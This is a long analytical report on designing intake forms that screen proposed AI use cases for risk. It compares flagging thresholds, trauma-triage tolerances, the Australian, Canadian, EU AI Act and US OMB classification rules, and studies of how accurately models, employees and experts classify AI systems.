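Without reviewers, the organisation would have to choose between controlling a use case and leaving it alone. *Decision curve analysis revisited* gives the rule for the equivalent medical choice: act when the expected gain from treating the sick exceeds the expected loss from treating the healthy. By that rule, the organisation would control a use case when p exceeds K ÷ (K + L), or 33%. When review is available, this cut-off is replaced by two, at 3.8% and 81%.

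Low thresholds are normal when missing a case can be fatal. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* discusses the example of malaria, which can kill young children and is fairly cheap to treat. Where malaria is endemic and no test is available, a fever alone therefore justifies treating a child. For patients with a suspected acute coronary syndrome, a group of conditions that includes heart attacks, *Pretest probability assessment derived from attribute matching* used Pauker and Kassirer's method to calculate a testing threshold of 2.0%.

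### Choosing between whole screens

An intake form doesn't print a probability for each use case, and a designer usually has to choose between complete forms. Decision curve analysis, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006, makes that comparison. It calculates a "net benefit" for each option, by a formula that *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* sets out:

Net benefit = sensitivity × base rate − (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate) × w

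The weight *w* is the odds at the threshold probability. At a threshold of 3.8%, *w* is about 0.039, so about 25 false flags cancel out one correct flag. The broad screen then has a net benefit of 0.084 and the narrow screen 0.076, compared with 0.065 for reviewing everything and zero for reviewing nothing.

The broad screen saves a net $3.5 million or so a year compared with the narrow one. It avoids another $6.75 million of losses but costs an extra $975,000 for reviews and $2.25 million for nine more sets of needless controls.

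Managers may never agree on L or K. *Decision curve analysis* describes the usual solution, which is to plot net benefit over every threshold a reasonable person might choose. The results for the two screens here, with a base rate of 10%, are as follows.

| Lowest probability that justifies a review | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Below 0.8% | Review everything |
| 0.8% to 7.7% | Broad screen |
| 7.7% to 47% | Narrow screen |
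| Above 47% | Review nothing |

Each boundary is the share of risky use cases in some group. For example, if the broad screen flags everything that the narrow one does, it flags 195 more use cases, 15 of them risky, which gives a boundary of 15 ÷ 195, or 7.7%. Managers who disagree about whether a review is worthwhile at a 2% or a 6% chance of risk can still agree on the broad screen.

The illustrative costs would have to change a good deal to reverse the result. If only one figure changes at a time, the narrow screen is better when L is below about $240,000, when a review costs more than about $23,000, or when needless controls cost more than about $640,000. If L is above about $2.5 million, reviewing everything is best.

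The base rate matters just as much. At a threshold of 3.8%, the broad screen is better than the narrow one only if more than about 5% of use cases are risky. If only 1% are risky, the broad screen needs about 148 extra reviews for each extra case it finds, and the narrow screen is better even when K is zero. The earlier sample of 200 proposals is large enough to choose between the screens, because its whole confidence interval lies above 5%, but the sample of 50 is too small.

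### Tolerances in trauma triage

Trauma care has published tolerances for both kinds of error. Ambulance crews must quickly decide whether an injured person needs a trauma centre, a hospital with specialised staff and equipment for severe injuries. *Under-triage* is the share of seriously injured patients they take elsewhere, and *over-triage* is the share of less seriously injured patients they take to one. The American College of Surgeons aims for at most 5% under-triage and 35% over-triage. In screening terms, that is a sensitivity of at least 95% and a specificity of at least 65%. The broad AI screen would meet both targets, but the narrow one would miss far too many cases.

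Newgard, Fischer and colleagues (2022), in *National Guideline for the Field Triage of Injured Patients*, explain that trauma systems accept more over-triage (false alarms) to avoid deaths. They cite a landmark study in which seriously injured adults treated at top-level trauma centres had 20% lower mortality in hospital, and 25% lower mortality after a year, than those treated at other hospitals. The benefit for older adults is less clear. A systematic review they cite found under-triage (misses) of 14% to 34% and over-triage of 12% to 31%, so over-triage was within the accepted limit but under-triage was well above its limit. Dutch authorities allow under-triage of up to 10%, according to *The influence of inter-hospital transfers on mortality in severely injured patients*.

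Little evidence supports the percentages. Davis, Dirks and colleagues (2017), in *Attempting to validate the overtriage/undertriage matrix at a Level I trauma center*, trace them through the American College of Surgeons' manuals. The 2006 edition accepted over-triage of 25% to 50% on the ground that this "was generally agreed", and the 2014 edition cut the range to 25% to 35%. Davis and colleagues found no study that validated either range. The College's *Resources for Optimal Care of the Injured Patient* (2022) still requires trauma centres to monitor both over-triage and under-triage rates, and a new edition takes effect in October 2027.

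Evidence on whether under-triaged patients do worse is mixed, partly because researchers define under-triage differently. Davis and colleagues studied a related decision at a trauma centre in California, whether to call out the full trauma team. They counted a patient as under-triaged if the full team had not come and the patient's injury score, which staff typically calculate after the patient goes home, was high. Of these patients, 4% died, compared with 7% of those the method counted as correctly triaged. A different study, cited in *Trauma team activation following motor vehicle accidents*, counted patients as under-triaged if they met one of the College's criteria for calling the full team but did not get it. Of these, 30% died, compared with 21% of correctly triaged patients.

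The two results are compatible. The California staff followed the criteria 99% of the time, so their "under-triaged" patients mostly had no obvious danger signs when they arrived. Ignoring a visible warning seems much more dangerous than missing severity that emerges later. But Davis and colleagues compared patients who differed from the start, so their result can't show that the full team would have made no difference.

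The meaning of a tolerance depends on its denominator. Davis and colleagues report 24% under-triage as a share of all patients who did not get the full team. As a share of the seriously injured, the definition Newgard and colleagues use, it would be 55% (1,256 of 2,282), while over-triage would fall from 45% to 18%. An organisation that copies the 5% tolerance without the right denominator could be reassured by a screen that misses half the systems it should flag.

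Economists have also asked whether the target for misses is worth its cost. *Cost-Effectiveness of Field Trauma Triage among Injured Adults* modelled three strategies using data on nearly 80,000 patients in the western United States.

| Strategy | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cost per QALY gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate sensitivity | 71.2% | 66.5% | Baseline |
| Current practice | 87.2% | 64.0% | $88,000 |
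| High sensitivity | 98.6% | 17.1% | $1,317,333 |

The high-sensitivity strategy would save 3.7 more lives a year in a trauma system, at a cost of $8.78 million. The analysis's conclusion that an approach consistent with national policy is not cost-effective goes a little too far, because the strategy it tested has 83% over-triage and the policy allows only 35%. A tool that met the targets for both over-triage and misses might well be worth the money. The model does show the cost of reaching the target for misses by loosening the criteria alone.

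The number of false alarms added for each extra case caught rises steeply at high sensitivity. In *An economic evaluation of triage tools for patients with suspected severe injuries in England*, Pollard, Fuller and colleagues (2022) compared nine tools that earlier researchers had derived from a single American dataset. Going from the tool with 90.4% sensitivity to the one with 94.8% cuts specificity from 58.4% to 18.7%. About 9% of the patients in their model were seriously injured, so this change adds roughly 90 unnecessary trips to a trauma centre for each additional serious case identified.

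The best tool also depends heavily on how much the health service will pay. At £20,000 per QALY, Pollard and colleagues favour a tool with a sensitivity of 28.4%. At close to £30,000, they favour one with 87.5%. Anyone who has to guess L for an AI system should expect to be at least this unsure about the right threshold.

AI designers should use the same calculation but not the 5% and 35% tolerances, because fixed tolerances don't account for the base rate. When 1% of use cases are risky, the broad AI screen meets both tolerances, but the narrow screen is the better choice. Unnecessary referrals also have different consequences in the two settings. A patient with minor injuries who goes to a trauma centre still gets treated, whereas a harmless AI project that goes to review has to wait.

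### When to flag readily

Flagging readily makes most sense when the harm would be severe and hard to reverse. L is the loss that a review prevents, so it is small if the organisation would soon notice the problem and could fix it, as with a chatbot that mixes up restaurant bookings. L is larger for a biased hiring tool, because most of the rejected applicants will have moved on by the time anyone finds the bias. If a correct catch would avoid a $50 million loss and the other figures stay the same, a review is worthwhile even at a probability of one in 2,600. No short form can clear a use case with that much confidence, so the designer should send every use case of that type to review, whatever the other answers are.

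Organisations are likely to set L too low, because much of the harm falls on outsiders. Suppose only $200,000 of the $500,000 loss would fall on the company and the rest on job applicants. A company that counts only its own losses will choose the narrow screen, although the broad one is better overall.

The case against flagging readily is mainly about delay. The $5,000 for a review covers the reviewers' time, but r should also include what the project loses by waiting. If a review takes four weeks and each week of delay costs the project $5,000, r rises to $25,000 and the narrow screen becomes the better choice. Delay may also deprive outsiders of benefits. For example, delaying a hospital tool that spots sepsis early could do more harm than the review prevents. Similarly, K should include both the cost of compliance and the value of useful features that a team drops to satisfy reviewers.

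When reviewers are scarce, a broad screen can be worse than a narrow one, even if the harm is serious. Suppose the organisation has time for only 170 reviews a year. If it uses the broad screen, reviews 170 of the 365 flags at random and lets the rest launch, it will find about 40 risky use cases. The narrow screen would find 72 with the same staff. Rushing through all 365 would not solve this, because overloaded reviewers are less accurate. The organisation has to hire more reviewers, rank the flags so that the likeliest cases are reviewed first, or narrow the screen.

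With a base rate near 10% and reviews that take days instead of months, the broad screen is the better default. A designer can also try to catch more risky use cases by distinguishing them from harmless ones more accurately, instead of lowering the bar for everyone. *Optimal Approach to Improving Trauma Triage Decisions* (2012) compared these two approaches for doctors who decide whether to transfer injured patients to trauma centres. In its model, a programme that made doctors more willing to transfer patients caught twice as many additional serious cases as one that trained them to recognise serious injuries, but it also sent more patients with minor injuries. Training cost $62,799 per QALY compared with current practice. Compared with training, making doctors more willing to transfer cost $104,975 for each additional QALY. Both programmes were hypothetical, and training was more cost-effective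 in only 62% of simulations. The ranking reversed when care at trauma centres was cheaper, because false alarms then mattered less. By the same logic, an organisation can use a crude form that flags a lot if its reviews are cheap and fast, but should work harder on the form's questions if reviews are slow and expensive.

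## Turning answers into a flag or a tier

The rule that combines the answers is a designer's main control over how readily a form flags use cases. A form with seven ordinary questions can flag half of all harmless use cases if a single "yes" is enough, or one in forty if it requires three.

Governments use at least four kinds of rule. Australia's National AI Centre flags a use case if any answer is "yes". Canada adds up points for the answers. The European Union's AI Act works as a legal decision tree, and the US government presumes that certain uses are high-impact unless an agency shows otherwise. A flag on the Australian form leads only to a conversation with senior leadership or a committee. Under the other three rules, the result directly triggers duties, so a false positive usually has more serious consequences.

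### One "yes" is enough

The National AI Centre asks whether a system:

- handles personal, sensitive or confidential information;
- deals with users freely and with little human oversight;
- acts autonomously at scale, or would be hard for people to control;
- makes or supports decisions about vulnerable or marginalised people;
- works in a regulated area or has legal effects on people;
- could cause harm that is hard to contest or reverse;
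- serves many purposes, or is easy to adapt to new ones.

This rule can build a sensitive screen out of weak questions. Say each question catches only 40% of risky use cases and clears 90% of harmless ones. If the answers are independent among use cases with the same true status, a risky one escapes only by getting seven "no" answers in a row:

Sensitivity = 1 − 0.6⁷ = 97%

Specificity = 0.9⁷ = 48%

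Each question wrongly flags only one in ten harmless use cases, but the form as a whole flags more than half of them. Every added question raises that share, and with twenty questions like these, the form would flag 88% of harmless use cases. A committee that adds a question after each incident will therefore eventually review nearly everything.

The designer can keep the questions and require more than one "yes". The table uses the running example of 1,000 use cases, 100 of them risky.

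| "Yes" answers needed | Sensitivity | Specificity | Use cases flagged | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 97% | 48% | 567 | 17% |
| Two | 84% | 85% | 219 | 38% |
| Three | 58% | 97% | 81 | 72% |

Lowering the threshold from two "yes" answers to one adds 348 reviews and finds 13 more risky use cases. About 3.8% of the added cases are risky, which matches the lowest probability that justified a review under the previous section's illustrative costs, so the two thresholds are about equally good on those costs. But counting answers gives every question equal weight, and a single "yes" about irreversible harm deserves more attention than one about confidential data.

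The independence assumption is also doubtful. The Centre's second and third questions both concern autonomy, for example, so a system that triggers one will often trigger the other. If all seven questions flagged the same use cases, the form would do no better than a single question, with 40% sensitivity and 90% specificity. If the questions overlapped as little as possible, the form could catch every risky use case but would wrongly flag 70% of the harmless ones. A designer therefore can't work out the form's accuracy from the accuracy of each question alone, and has to measure it on completed forms.

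The Centre's seventh question could lower specificity the most. It covers systems that people can easily adapt through loosely controlled interfaces, and its examples include anything based on a general-purpose language model such as GPT-5. Such systems make up a large share of current proposals. Suppose the answer is "yes" for 80% of proposals, risky and harmless alike. The full form would then flag about four more risky use cases and 383 more harmless ones than a form with only the other six questions. It would clear only 11% of harmless use cases.

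The Centre's own example of a less important project, a restaurant-booking chatbot, would probably fail this test. It collects customers' names and phone numbers, so the answer to the first question is "yes". The answer to the second may also be "yes" if the chatbot composes its own replies, and the answer to the seventh is "yes" if it uses a language model. Yet the Centre says screening should stop such projects from overwhelming the people in charge of governance.

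The question addresses a real risk, since a customer might persuade a booking chatbot to give advice on allergies. The Centre also lets organisations change the questions, and a false alarm takes little time to handle if it leads only to a short conversation with a manager. But an organisation that sends every flag to full review should rewrite this question first. The organisation could ask what users can make the system do beyond its approved task, and whether the team has tried this.

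### Adding up points

Under a points rule, several moderate concerns can add up to a high tier, but one minor "yes" does not trigger it. The Government of Canada divides its 65 risk questions into six areas.

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| Total | 65 | 169 |

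The impact level depends on the risk score as a percentage of 169 points. Level I is 25% or less, Level II is 26% to 50%, Level III is 51% to 75%, and Level IV is 76% or more. Another 41 questions cover mitigation and are worth up to 77 points. A department that earns at least 80% of those points can deduct 15% from its risk score.

For example, a system with a raw risk score of 95 has 56% of the maximum, which puts it at Level III. The deduction requires 80% of the 77 possible mitigation points, or 61.6, so a department with 61 points gets no deduction and the system stays at Level III. With 62 points, the risk score falls to 80.75, or 48% of the maximum, and the system drops to Level II.

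That one point can change which requirements apply. Under an earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a human had to make the final decision at Level III but not at Level II. Level III also required staff to complete training courses and the head of the department to approve the system.

The 62nd mitigation point lowers the risk score by 14.25 points, while the 61 before it and the 15 after it have no effect. Any system with a raw score from 87 to 99 would drop from Level III to Level II this way. The deciding point can come from any mitigation question, including one about consultation, even if the main risk lies in the data. The deduction rewards departments for planning safeguards, and 80% is a demanding standard. But the score gives a department just below that threshold a strong reason to find one more point, and no reason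 to do more after reaching it.

The points rule can also dilute a severe harm. A system with the maximum score for both impact and decision has 60 points, or 36% of the total, which is only Level II. It needs 27 more points from the other areas to be clearly in Level III, and 69 of the remaining 109 points to reach Level IV.

Most systems with a severe impact would also score points elsewhere, particularly if they use personal data, but the exceptions are worrying. For example, a system that approves safety permits for industrial sites using only engineering measurements would score few points for privacy, even though a wrong approval could kill people. The any-"yes" rule would flag this system because regulated areas and irreversible harm each have their own question.

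The weights are a matter of judgment. Kaye, in *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*, reports that the team in charge sets the points for each question by its significance relative to the others, and has adjusted the scoring as it added questions. As a result, data can contribute slightly more to the total than impact, 55 points compared with 52. That may be sensible for a government that handles a lot of personal records, but a company that copied the tool would also copy that priority.

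Canada's instruction to give unknown answers the lowest score makes misses more likely. This is cautious for mitigation questions, since the department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm, but for risk questions it means treating an unknown risk as the lowest one. If the system with 95 points has 12 of them in questions the department can't answer, its score falls to 83, or 49%, which moves it to Level II just as good mitigation would. Departments repeat the assessment before production, when they should know more, so they will correct some of these errors.

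### A legal decision tree

A decision tree avoids adding things up, because at each step one answer settles the matter or leads to another question. Article 6 of the EU AI Act works roughly as follows:

1. Is the AI a safety component of a product covered by certain EU laws, or such a product itself, and does the product need a third-party conformity assessment? If so, the AI is high-risk.
2. If not, does its intended purpose appear in Annex III, a list that includes uses in recruitment, education and credit? If it doesn't, the AI is not high-risk.
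3. Does a listed system profile people? If so, it is high-risk.
4. Does a listed system that does no profiling pose no significant risk of harm, because it only performs a limited task? If so, Article 6(3) exempts it. Otherwise it is high-risk.

WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog, describes four kinds of limited task: a narrow procedural task, improving work a human has already finished, detecting patterns or deviations in human decisions, and preparatory work. A tool that organises the information in CVs so recruiters can search it may be exempt. According to Cuatrecasas, a system that produces a specific recommendation or evaluation can't count as preparatory, so the hiring tool from earlier isn't exempt, even leaving profiling aside.

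These examples come from the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which do not appear to be final yet. The Commission's help page, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, still describes them as a draft to be formally adopted after a consultation that ran until 23 July. Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, reports that the Commission promised a final version by the end of 2026.

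The draft and the Australian form treat general-purpose systems differently. WSGR Data Advisor explains that under the draft, a system's intended purpose may include high-risk uses unless the provider clearly excludes them, and a broad disclaimer isn't enough. Foreseeable misuse does not by itself count as part of the intended purpose. A chatbot offered only for restaurant bookings should therefore pass, whatever model it uses. The draft also treats several AI systems as one if their outputs feed into the same decision, which makes it harder to escape the rules by splitting a hiring tool into small "preparatory" parts.

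A tree like this produces few false positives among uses unlike those on the list, but it misses dangers that the list leaves out. For example, the draft counts a system as high-risk if it predicts whether a particular person will become a victim of crime, but not if it predicts whether crime will happen in a particular place. The second kind can also do harm if its errors keep sending police to the same neighbourhood.

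The exceptions can only remove flags, so they reduce false positives but increase misses. Suppose a list flags 90 of 100 risky systems and 300 of 900 harmless ones, and its exceptions then release half of the flagged harmless systems and a tenth of the flagged risky ones. Of the 159 systems released, nine are risky, or 5.7%. With the earlier illustrative costs, a review was worthwhile above 3.8%, so if a flag led only to a review, it would be better to review these systems than to release them. But under the AI Act, a flag leads to a full set of duties on risk management, data and documentation. Without reviewers to clear false alarms, controls were worthwhile only above 33%, so the exceptions would be justified. An organisation that copies the Act's exceptions into its own intake form, where a flag leads only to a review, may therefore release too many risky systems.

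The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, narrows what counts as a safety component. An AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. A function that only adds convenience or improves performance doesn't qualify. The narrower definition should remove some false positives, but it makes the first step depend more on how a provider describes its product.

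Providers that use an Article 6(3) exception must still document their reasoning before they sell the system, and authorities can ask to see that reasoning. Providers must also register the system in an EU database, though with less information than before. The registrations give regulators a list of the systems that came closest to being high-risk, which is a good place to look for mistakes.

The European Union also postponed the duties for high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. One reason is that the technical standards were late. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one, according to the European Parliament's research service. Meanwhile, companies can already use the tree to classify their systems.

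### Presumption and rebuttal

The American rule also starts from a list but has a different procedure for exempting a listed use. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), usually called M-25-21, lists 15 categories of use that are presumed to be high-impact. They include medical diagnosis, forecasting crime, deciding who gets federal benefits, and hiring. An official who thinks a listed use does not meet the definition of high-impact must explain why in writing to the agency's Chief AI Officer, who can later reverse the decision. The agency must normally publish a summary of the decision and the reasons for it.

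For listed uses, this reverses the usual default. A Canadian department that does nothing about a gap in its knowledge gets a lower score, whereas if an American agency does nothing, the use stays high-impact. The safeguard is weaker for unlisted uses. Agencies are supposed to apply the general definition to those too, but the memo requires a written explanation only for listed ones, so there may be no record to check if an official wrongly dismisses an unlisted use.

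The wording is also partly circular. The list covers AI that serves as "a principal basis" for an agency's decision or action, and the usual way to rebut the presumption is to show that the AI is not a principal basis. An agency could therefore argue that the presumption never applied and document nothing. Kupor (2026), the director of the government's personnel office, rules this out for hiring tools in the memo *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*. He tells agencies to check the category first, then ask whether the AI is a principal basis and document the answer.

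Agencies use the rebuttal fairly often. AI Analytics and FedScoop both counted 110 presumed high-impact uses in OMB's consolidated 2025 inventory that agencies declined to label high-impact. Agencies labelled 445 uses high-impact. If all 445 were on the list of presumed uses, agencies rebutted the presumption in 20% of cases (110 of 555), and if some were not, the rate was higher. The count excludes any use that an agency treated as never presumed high-impact.

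It is unknown how many of the 110 are misses. Valerie Wirtschafter, who did the Brookings analysis, told FedScoop that many agencies gave "principal basis" as their reason and called the definition "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, who found the phrase hard to apply, warned that it could serve as a loophole. FedScoop also reports that several agencies edited their inventories around the April 2026 deadline for meeting the safeguards or stopping the use, and that some removed the high-impact label. They may have removed it to avoid the safeguards, or because the deadline led officials to look closely and correct honest mistakes.

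Screening or ranking applicants is presumed high-impact, and Kupor shows what a good rebuttal would need to contain. The AI is typically not a principal basis for the decision if an official reviews the whole application, judges it against the requirements and justifies the result from the underlying documents, rather than simply approving the AI's output. Suppose a federal agency used the hiring tool from earlier and its recruiters read only the top fifty CVs. The ranking would be the only reason for rejecting the applicant in fifty-first place, so the tool should stay high-impact. The agency could change that by having officials read every application, but it would lose much of the time the tool was meant to save.

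An intake screen can apply this test only to a plan, because whether officials really read the files depends on what they do after launch. Kupor's model wording deals with this by making agencies revisit the decision if tests or audits show that the human review is not working as documented. Any organisation that lets teams rebut a flag should do the same, and give each rebuttal an expiry date.

A listed use can also be excused from some or all of the minimum safeguards without a rebuttal. OMB exempts small, temporary pilots if the Chief AI Officer certifies them, and lets the same officer waive individual safeguards for a high-impact use. The count of 110 rebuttals therefore understates how many listed uses run without the full set of safeguards.

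Even so, presumption with rebuttal is probably the best of the four structures to copy. It keeps obvious candidates in the high tier by default, and whenever a system leaves that tier, there is a written reason that someone can check. Its weak point is the test for rebuttal, but an organisation can replace that test and keep the rest of the structure.

### Writing questions and rules that work

A form should collect observable facts before judgments. To answer a question about "meaningful human oversight" or "principal basis", a team has to interpret a standard and apply it to its own project, and it would usually prefer one of the two answers. Facts are easier to check later, and they let reviewers apply the standard themselves.

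| Judgment in the current rules | Facts a form could ask for |
|---|---|
| Is there meaningful human oversight? | Who sees each output before it takes effect, and how many must that person check in an hour? |
| Is the AI a principal basis for the decision? | Can someone be turned down before a person has read the full file? |
| Can people easily adapt the system to other purposes? | Can users type their own instructions, and which data and tools can the system reach? |
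| Would harm be hard to contest or reverse? | How can an affected person get a decision changed, and how long does that take? |

Factual questions cover only the dangers the designer thought of, so a team can answer them all truthfully without mentioning an important one. The form should therefore end with an open question about anything else that worries the team, and a serious answer should be enough for a flag.

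Points are useful for ranking moderate risks, but a few severe ones should set a minimum tier that no total can lower. In symbols:

Final tier = max(tier from points, highest tier set by any trigger)

For example, a possibility of death or irreversible loss of liberty could put a system in at least Level III. The industrial permit system would then get a human decision-maker even if it scored no points for data. Mitigation should lower a tier set by a trigger only if it addresses the harm that set off the trigger, so an extra consultation could not offset a risk of explosions.

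The list of triggers has to be short because, as with the any-"yes" rule, a single "yes" is enough to flag a use case. Three independent triggers that each clear 98% of harmless use cases would together wrongly flag about 53 of the 900, and seven that each clear 90% would wrongly flag about 470. A proposed trigger that would apply to most of the organisation's projects should count towards the points score instead or be dropped.

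Tiers always have boundaries, so scores near one need separate treatment. An organisation can have a person briefly review any score within, say, five points of a boundary. It can also award credit for mitigation gradually, so that no single point affects the result much more than the others.

The form should record which answer caused each flag, and the team should add a sentence on the facts behind that answer, such as "the system rejects applicants and recruiters do not read their CVs". The reviewer then knows where to start, and a team that ticked the wrong box has a chance to notice. The results page of Canada's tool already shows why a system received its level.

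Recording the reasons for each flag also lets the organisation work out what each question contributes. After a year, it can count how many use cases each question flagged on its own and how many of those flags reviewers confirmed. If the question about general-purpose models was the only trigger for 380 flags and reviewers confirmed four, the organisation has good grounds to rewrite it. Deleting it would be riskier if those four were severe.

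### When nobody knows the answer

The National AI Centre tells teams to answer its form as accurately as they can at this stage, but the form has no "don't know" option, so unsure teams have to guess. Canada's instruction at least makes everyone guess in the same direction, though it is the wrong direction for risk questions. OMB uses the opposite default for agencies' inventories, telling them to include a use if they are unsure whether to list it. However, an extra inventory entry takes little work compared with an extra review.

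The seven-question form illustrates the drawbacks of each default if we assume that teams can't answer 10% of the questions for risky and harmless use cases alike.

| Treatment of unknown answers | Risky use cases flagged (of 100) | Harmless use cases flagged (of 900) |
|---|---|---|
| Count as "no" | 95.6 | 435 |
| Count as "yes" | 98.7 | 694 |
| Find out, then answer | 97.2 | 470 |

Counting every unknown as a "yes" adds 262 reviews, one for each form with at least one unknown and no "yes", and catches three more risky use cases. Only about 1.2% of those extra flags are correct, well below the 3.8% that would justify a review. Finding out the answers would take much less work, because someone would have to follow up on all 262 forms but only about 36 would then need a full review.

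These figures change if a "don't know" answer is a sign of risk. A team that has bought a tool and doesn't know what data the vendor used, or what happens when the tool fails, may well have a riskier project than a team that can answer. In that case, counting "don't know" as "yes" catches more risky use cases for the same number of reviews. An organisation can check whether this holds for its own projects only if it records "don't know" as a separate answer.

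The form should therefore offer "don't know" as a third option and ask who can find out, and by when. For a question that sets a minimum tier, "don't know" should count as "yes" until someone finds out, because a miss there would have severe consequences. For a question worth points, the organisation can calculate the total twice, once with the lowest possible score and once with the highest. If the Canadian system has 83 known points and 12 uncertain ones, its total lies between 83 and 95. That could mean Level II or Level III, so somebody needs to find the answer. With 50 known points and 12 uncertain ones, it is at Level II either way, so the team can carry on.

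A team that fills in the form early may not have chosen a vendor or decided who will check the outputs, so it can't answer every question yet. The organisation can clear such a project on a stated condition, for example that a person reads every application before it is rejected, and screen it again if the plan changes. If an important answer is still missing just before launch, the project should go to the reviewers, who can demand the information from the vendor or refuse to approve the system without it.

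## Checking whether the answers and classifications are right

A good screening rule still gives wrong results if the answers it relies on are wrong. Teams may misread a question, lack the facts or want to avoid a review. Most of the evidence on this comes from studies that asked people or language models to sort systems into the risk classes of the EU AI Act. Some studies measured accuracy by comparing the answers with a reference standard. Others measured only agreement among the answers, which can be high even when they are all wrong.

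### Five models and two experts

The study of German startups that produced the 25.4% base rate also has the most detailed accuracy figures. The appliedAI Institute for Europe used a language model to collect descriptions of each startup's use cases from the web. Five other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google and Mistral, then classified every use case. The tool used the most common label, or the lower-risk one in a tie. Two experts independently checked every result, and if either disagreed with the label, they discussed it and chose the class they found most reasonable.

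The table compares the tool's labels with the experts' final ones. The middle risk class covers systems such as chatbots, whose users must be told they are dealing with AI.

| Experts' final label | Tool: high-risk | Tool: transparency duties | Tool: low-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 142 | 0 | 0 |
| Transparency duties | 6 | 140 | 1 |
| Low-risk | 49 | 2 | 219 |

The tool flagged all 142 high-risk startups (a sensitivity of 100%) and did not flag 362 of the 417 others (a specificity of 87%). Of the 197 startups it flagged, 142 were high-risk, so its positive predictive value is 72%. The European Commission assumed a base rate of 5% to 15%. With the same error rates, the positive predictive value would fall to about 57% at a base rate of 15% and 29% at a base rate of 5%.

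The perfect sensitivity is hard to believe. The experts saw the tool's label before choosing their own, so they may have accepted some labels they would not have picked unprompted. They changed 58 labels, and 57 of those changes lowered the risk class. The tool's rule for ties favoured the lower class, which should have produced at least a few misses, although its errors may really have been almost entirely towards the higher class. The descriptions also came from the startups' own websites, and an expert who reads a harmless description labelled "low-risk" has little reason to look for dangers the website omits.

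The 142 also exclude the 69 unclear startups, which are the hardest cases. If a quarter of these were high-risk and the tool would have cleared them all, its sensitivity would be 89%. The developers rewrote the models' instructions when the models got most use cases of a certain type wrong, so they partly tested the tool on cases they had used to improve it. The Institute says it wanted an exploratory map, not a regulatory certification, and its checks were reasonable for that purpose, but they don't justify trusting the tool to clear projects without further review.

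The specificity is more believable, since the experts had to overrule the tool to call a flag false. It may even be higher for an organisation that screens one use case at a time. A startup counted as a false positive if the tool wrongly flagged any of its use cases, and the average startup had about four. If the errors were independent, a false-positive rate of 13% per startup would mean about 3.5% per use case.

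### Practitioners who classify their own systems

Few teams that fill in intake forms include an expert on the AI Act. Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025), in *Self-Service or Not?*, studied 78 employees of a large industrial company who used a web tool to classify AI systems on their own. The tool turned the Act's rules into a series of questions, with definitions, examples, links to the law and an expert's contact details. Of the employees, 67 worked unobserved. The researchers watched the other 11 classify their own projects, which ranged from heating controls to software that detects fights on trains.

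The observed employees often struggled to decide whether their software was an "AI system". They also found "safety component" difficult, partly because the Act's definition differs from the one in the EU's Machinery Regulation, which an engineer may know better. They had trouble with "direct interaction with natural persons" and "synthetically generated content" too. When asked about prohibited practices, several people thought about how someone might misuse their system instead of what they intended it to do, and their systems often ended up in the wrong class.

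One question asked whether any of 20 EU product laws required a third-party assessment of the system. Answering it takes detailed knowledge of each law, which most engineers don't have. Of the 67 people who worked unobserved, 21 had difficulty with particular questions, and nine of them named this one.

Ten of the observed employees answered a follow-up survey, and half said they felt confident classifying a system with the tool. Schnitzer and colleagues saw several misclassifications but did not score the answers, so the study doesn't show how often people were wrong or whether the confident ones did better. Only six of the 67 opened the expert's contact details, even though the group rated access to an expert very highly. People who misread a term often don't realise it, so a form should not depend on them to ask for help.

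An earlier experiment, reported in *Enhancing AI Systems Classification Framework*, did measure accuracy. Sixteen people, some with legal backgrounds, classified systems using only the draft Act and then again with a decision tree. People unfamiliar with the law were much more accurate and faster with the tree, but everyone used it second, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

### How much experts agree

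Experts also disagree about some systems. In *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation*, Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues (2026) tested TERE4AI, a tool that reads a system's public documentation and works out its risk class under the Act. They asked five AI ethics experts for their own classifications of two systems. All five called a tool that ranks résumés high-risk. The other system marks out structures in medical scans and predicts statistics about the patient's body. Three experts called it high-risk, one called it prohibited and one could not tell.

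The researchers chose the imaging tool because the fact that decides its class is open to dispute, so the split doesn't show how often experts disagree about ordinary systems. The experts weren't lawyers, and they had seen TERE4AI's output. The split is also less serious for an intake screen than it looks, because prohibited systems, high-risk systems and systems that an expert can't classify all need review.

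Raw agreement can make reviewers look more consistent than they are. Suppose two reviewers read the same 100 use cases and each flags ten. They flag five in common and both clear the same 85, so they agree on 90%. But two people who each flagged ten at random would agree on about 82%, because most use cases would get two clearances anyway. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

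Kappa here is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. If each reviewer had flagged 50 use cases and still agreed on 90%, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.80. *Krippendorff's alpha* applies the same idea to any number of raters. It can also treat scores of 1 and 5 as a bigger disagreement than scores of 4 and 5.

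Kappa corrects for chance agreement, which can reverse a ranking based on raw agreement. For *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), two researchers labelled the AI risks that companies mention in their annual filings. They agreed more often on reputational risk (95.5% of labels) than on societal risk (93%), but kappa was lower for reputational risk (0.75) than for societal risk (0.82). Those figures imply that chance alone would have produced 82% agreement on reputational risk and only 61% on societal risk.

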